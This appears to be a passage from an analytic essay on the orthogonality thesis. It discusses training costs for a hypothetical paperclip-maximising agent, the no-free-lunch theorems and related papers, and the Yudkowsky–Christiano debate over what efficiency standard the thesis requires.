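For the strong form of the thesis, it matters whether the 10,000 units are part of the difficulty of B itself. Some goals are difficult whichever agent has them. Arbital's example is an agent that wants a certain scrambled summary of the state of the universe (its SHA512 hash) to equal zero as often as possible. Nobody knows how to control that summary, and paying someone to do it wouldn't help.

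There is a good argument for treating training the same way. Anyone who wants many paperclips has to search for a policy that produces them, and training is such a search. A human whom the aliens paid to make paperclips would also have to learn metallurgy.

However, Yudkowsky's rule that only the search for external actions counts seems to exclude training, because changing one's own parameters isn't obviously an external action.

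It seems best to split the cost. The part that any agent without the skill would incur, whatever its reason for wanting the skill, belongs to B. The part that an agent incurs only because of its final goal is the extra difficulty that the strong form denies. In the paperclip maker's case, the 10,000 units would belong to B. If its final goal also required checking that the new network serves that goal, and the check added 5 percent to the cost of training, those 500 units would be extra difficulty. Training would then produce a net gain from the 215th deal onward instead of the 205th.

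The split matters for the learner and the self-retraining agent because the resources they use in training count toward their efficiency. The trained system already has its skills when it starts, so the resources used to train it don't count.

### No free lunch

*Orthogonality is expensive* says that the cost of generality is a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which would mean that no amount of engineering could remove it. The theorem comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns an algorithm that looks for good values of an unknown function f. The algorithm picks a point x, learns f(x), and uses everything it has seen so far to pick a new point, never the same one twice. The set X of points and the set Y of possible values are both finite. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write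 the theorem as follows. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m, any score k and any way c of scoring the results,

Σ(f in F) δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ(f in F) δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

F is the set of all functions from X to Y. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a finds in m steps on function f. δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which an algorithm gets the score k. The two counts are always the same, so every algorithm, including one that picks points at random, does equally well on average over all functions, weighted equally.

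For example, suppose each of four closed boxes contains a 0 or a 1, so there are 16 possible arrangements. A searcher opens the first box and finds a 0. Eight arrangements remain, and each unopened box contains a 1 in exactly four of them. Opening the first box gives the searcher no information about the others, so no choice of the next box is better than any other. The same is true after every later step.

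If each function stands for a goal, and its value measures how well an action serves that goal, the theorem implies that a learner that beats chance on A must do worse than chance on some other goals. This doesn't prove that a general learner is impossible, because most functions in F have no pattern, and the corresponding goals would be about as hopeless to pursue as the one about the universe's hash.

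Igel and Toussaint report a sharper version of the theorem, in which the equality holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which point has which value in any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. Suppose exactly one of the four boxes contains a prize, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Shuffling only moves the prize to another box, so the set is closed, and every search order needs 2.5 looks on average. If the prize is only ever in the first two boxes, the set isn't closed. A searcher who starts with those two needs 1.5 looks on average, and one who leaves them until last needs 3.5.

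Few sets are closed in this way. For the four boxes, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of arrangements are closed. Igel and Toussaint also show that ordinary regularities break the condition. For example, it fails if neighbouring points never differ in value by the largest possible amount, as when a small change to a recipe never turns the best cake into the worst. Shuffling the points could put the best and worst next to each other. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that the theorem constrains average performance over a class and does not make algorithms equal on each objective. It also reports that performance on the sum of two objectives couldn't be inferred from performance on each alone, so an agent trained for A and for B may not be good at a mixture of the two.

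In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that he never meant equal weighting as a description of reality. He also argues that knowing real problems are unequally likely isn't enough to choose an algorithm. How well an algorithm does depends on how closely it matches the actual distribution of problems, and it can be mismatched to a structured world as easily as to a random one. In the boxes example, a searcher who leaves the first two boxes until last does worse than one who picks at random.

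In his most striking example, two scientists have the same set of learning methods. Both test the methods on held-out data, but one uses whichever did best and the other uses whichever did worst. Without some assumption about the world, the theorems give no reason to prefer the first scientist. Everybody prefers the first, so everybody is making such an assumption, although it is hard to write down.

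*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence about what the match consists of. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The chance that a random string has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000, but real datasets compress very well. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. When the researchers turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, networks built for computer vision still learned to predict the labels. Untrained language models with random weights also preferred simple sequences. This is good evidence that one kind of learner can serve many human purposes. It is weaker evidence about goals that no human has, because all the datasets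 were ones that people had found worth collecting.

A preference for simplicity may also help less with searching than with predicting. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) give more weight to functions with shorter programs, much as AIXI does with its explanations. They prove that some algorithms then do better than others, but only by a small margin. Under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm finds the maximum much faster than random search, so a simple world is not enough for a general optimiser to do well.

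A learner cannot get its starting assumptions entirely from experience. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine a population of creatures. Each computes a fixed function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns one in the same range. Each day the world presents one number, and only creatures that return that number survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three. If the first population contained every function in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on a new number the next day, because 19¹⁶ functions fit the first three days and they are evenly divided over what to return for it. The same argument applies to using earlier problems to learn how to learn the next one.

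Their own proposal is to favour short programs, where "short" is relative to the information a learner already has. They prove that another predictor can beat this ideal method only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. The ideal method is incomputable, but the result is useful for thinking about the common start in the learner's measure. What a system learned from A is part of the information it has when it begins B. That gives it a head start only to the extent that it is information about B, however long the system spent on A.

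In any case, the theorem doesn't address how much computation planning takes. Wolpert and Macready compare algorithms by the number of points they evaluate, not by how long they take to compute, and the difference between 50 units and 1 unit per decision is a difference in computation. They also exclude methods that exploit the structure of partial solutions, and a planner that knows the rules of chess has far more information than the value of each finished game. The claim in *Orthogonality is expensive* that generality takes extra computation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the engineering the essay describes, not from this theorem. Since the theorem treats all goals alike, it also gives no reason to think that capable agents would have kind goals more often than silly ones.

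### Ninety-five percent or nearly all

Yudkowsky and Christiano had different views of how efficient an agent with an odd goal has to be for the strong form to count as true. In a December 2015 comment on Arbital's entry, Christiano (2015) was surprised at how confident readers were in the thesis, with some putting it at 99 percent. He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a dumb search with unlimited computing power, or whether they also had to be efficient. If they had to be efficient, he thought 99 percent was "clearly crazy".

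Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser can exist that is, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed that 95 percent wouldn't be enough and that the thesis required asymptotic equivalence, where the agent's relative efficiency approaches 100 percent as agents become more sophisticated. Even if 50 percent were enough, he would have called the thesis only "very likely". He added that the disagreement wasn't especially important.

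With the invented numbers, a specialist that happened to start with the skill has used n units after n decisions, while the self-retraining agent has used 10,000 + n. The agent's relative efficiency is therefore n/(10,000 + n), which is 9 percent at 1,000 decisions and 95 percent at 190,000, and approaches 100 percent as n grows. Because it trains only once, an agent that runs long enough meets both standards.

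When the overhead recurs with every decision, by contrast, an agent that uses 1.05 units of resources where another uses 1 stays at about 95 percent efficiency forever. It meets Yudkowsky's standard from the first day and never meets Christiano's. Most of the possible failures Christiano listed are of this recurring kind. An agent might need a constant fraction of its resources to redirect skills for optimising sensory data towards other ends. Or complex goals might take slightly more resources to maintain. If an agent devotes a ten-millionth of a percent of its storage to its goal, there is a limit to how small a part of its behaviour the goal can inform.

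Training can also recur if the world keeps changing or the agent keeps needing new skills. An agent that needs a new skill every 1,000 decisions never gets above 9 percent of the specialist's efficiency. But no real specialist could have trained for all those skills in advance with the same resources, so the gap would be much smaller, and perhaps zero, if the comparison included both agents' training.

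Computer scientists often accept a looser standard than either. Russell and Subramanian define a program as asymptotically bounded-optimal, roughly, if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would make it as good as the best program on all sufficiently hard problems. A program that always runs half as fast as the best one meets this definition. "Asymptotic" therefore means something much stricter in Christiano's comment than in their paper.

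A short calculation confirms Christiano's estimate that a 5 percent handicap leaves a project about a 48 percent chance in a two-way race. He assumes that productivity is lognormal with a typical factor of two, so on a logarithmic scale each project's productivity has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693. The difference between two independent projects has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or 0.980. A 5 percent handicap shifts the average difference by ln 0.95, or −0.051. The handicapped project's chance of winning is then

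Φ(−0.051 / 0.980) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.479

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The handicap costs only about two percentage points because luck matters so much more than 5 percent of productivity.

The handicap matters more when luck plays a smaller role. If productivity typically varied by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the handicapped project would win about 35 percent of the time. A longer race also makes the handicap matter more, because luck averages out. If productivity varied by a factor of 2 but the race had 100 independent stages, and the project with the higher average log productivity won, the handicapped project would win about 30 percent of the time. With the same factor of 2 and a single stage, a project that was only half as efficient as its rival would win about 24 percent of the time.

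Taking his other views into account, Christiano estimated the harm from a 5 percent efficiency loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hoped that even slight coordination between the competitors could avoid it. He worried more about how easily people misjudge efficiency. Someone may argue that one approach to AI is 10 percent as effective as another when it is 0.0001 percent as effective. In his model, a project at 10 percent wins about one race in a hundred, while a project at 0.0001 percent has practically no chance. He therefore preferred to hold designs to asymptotic equivalence until someone shows that it can't be achieved.
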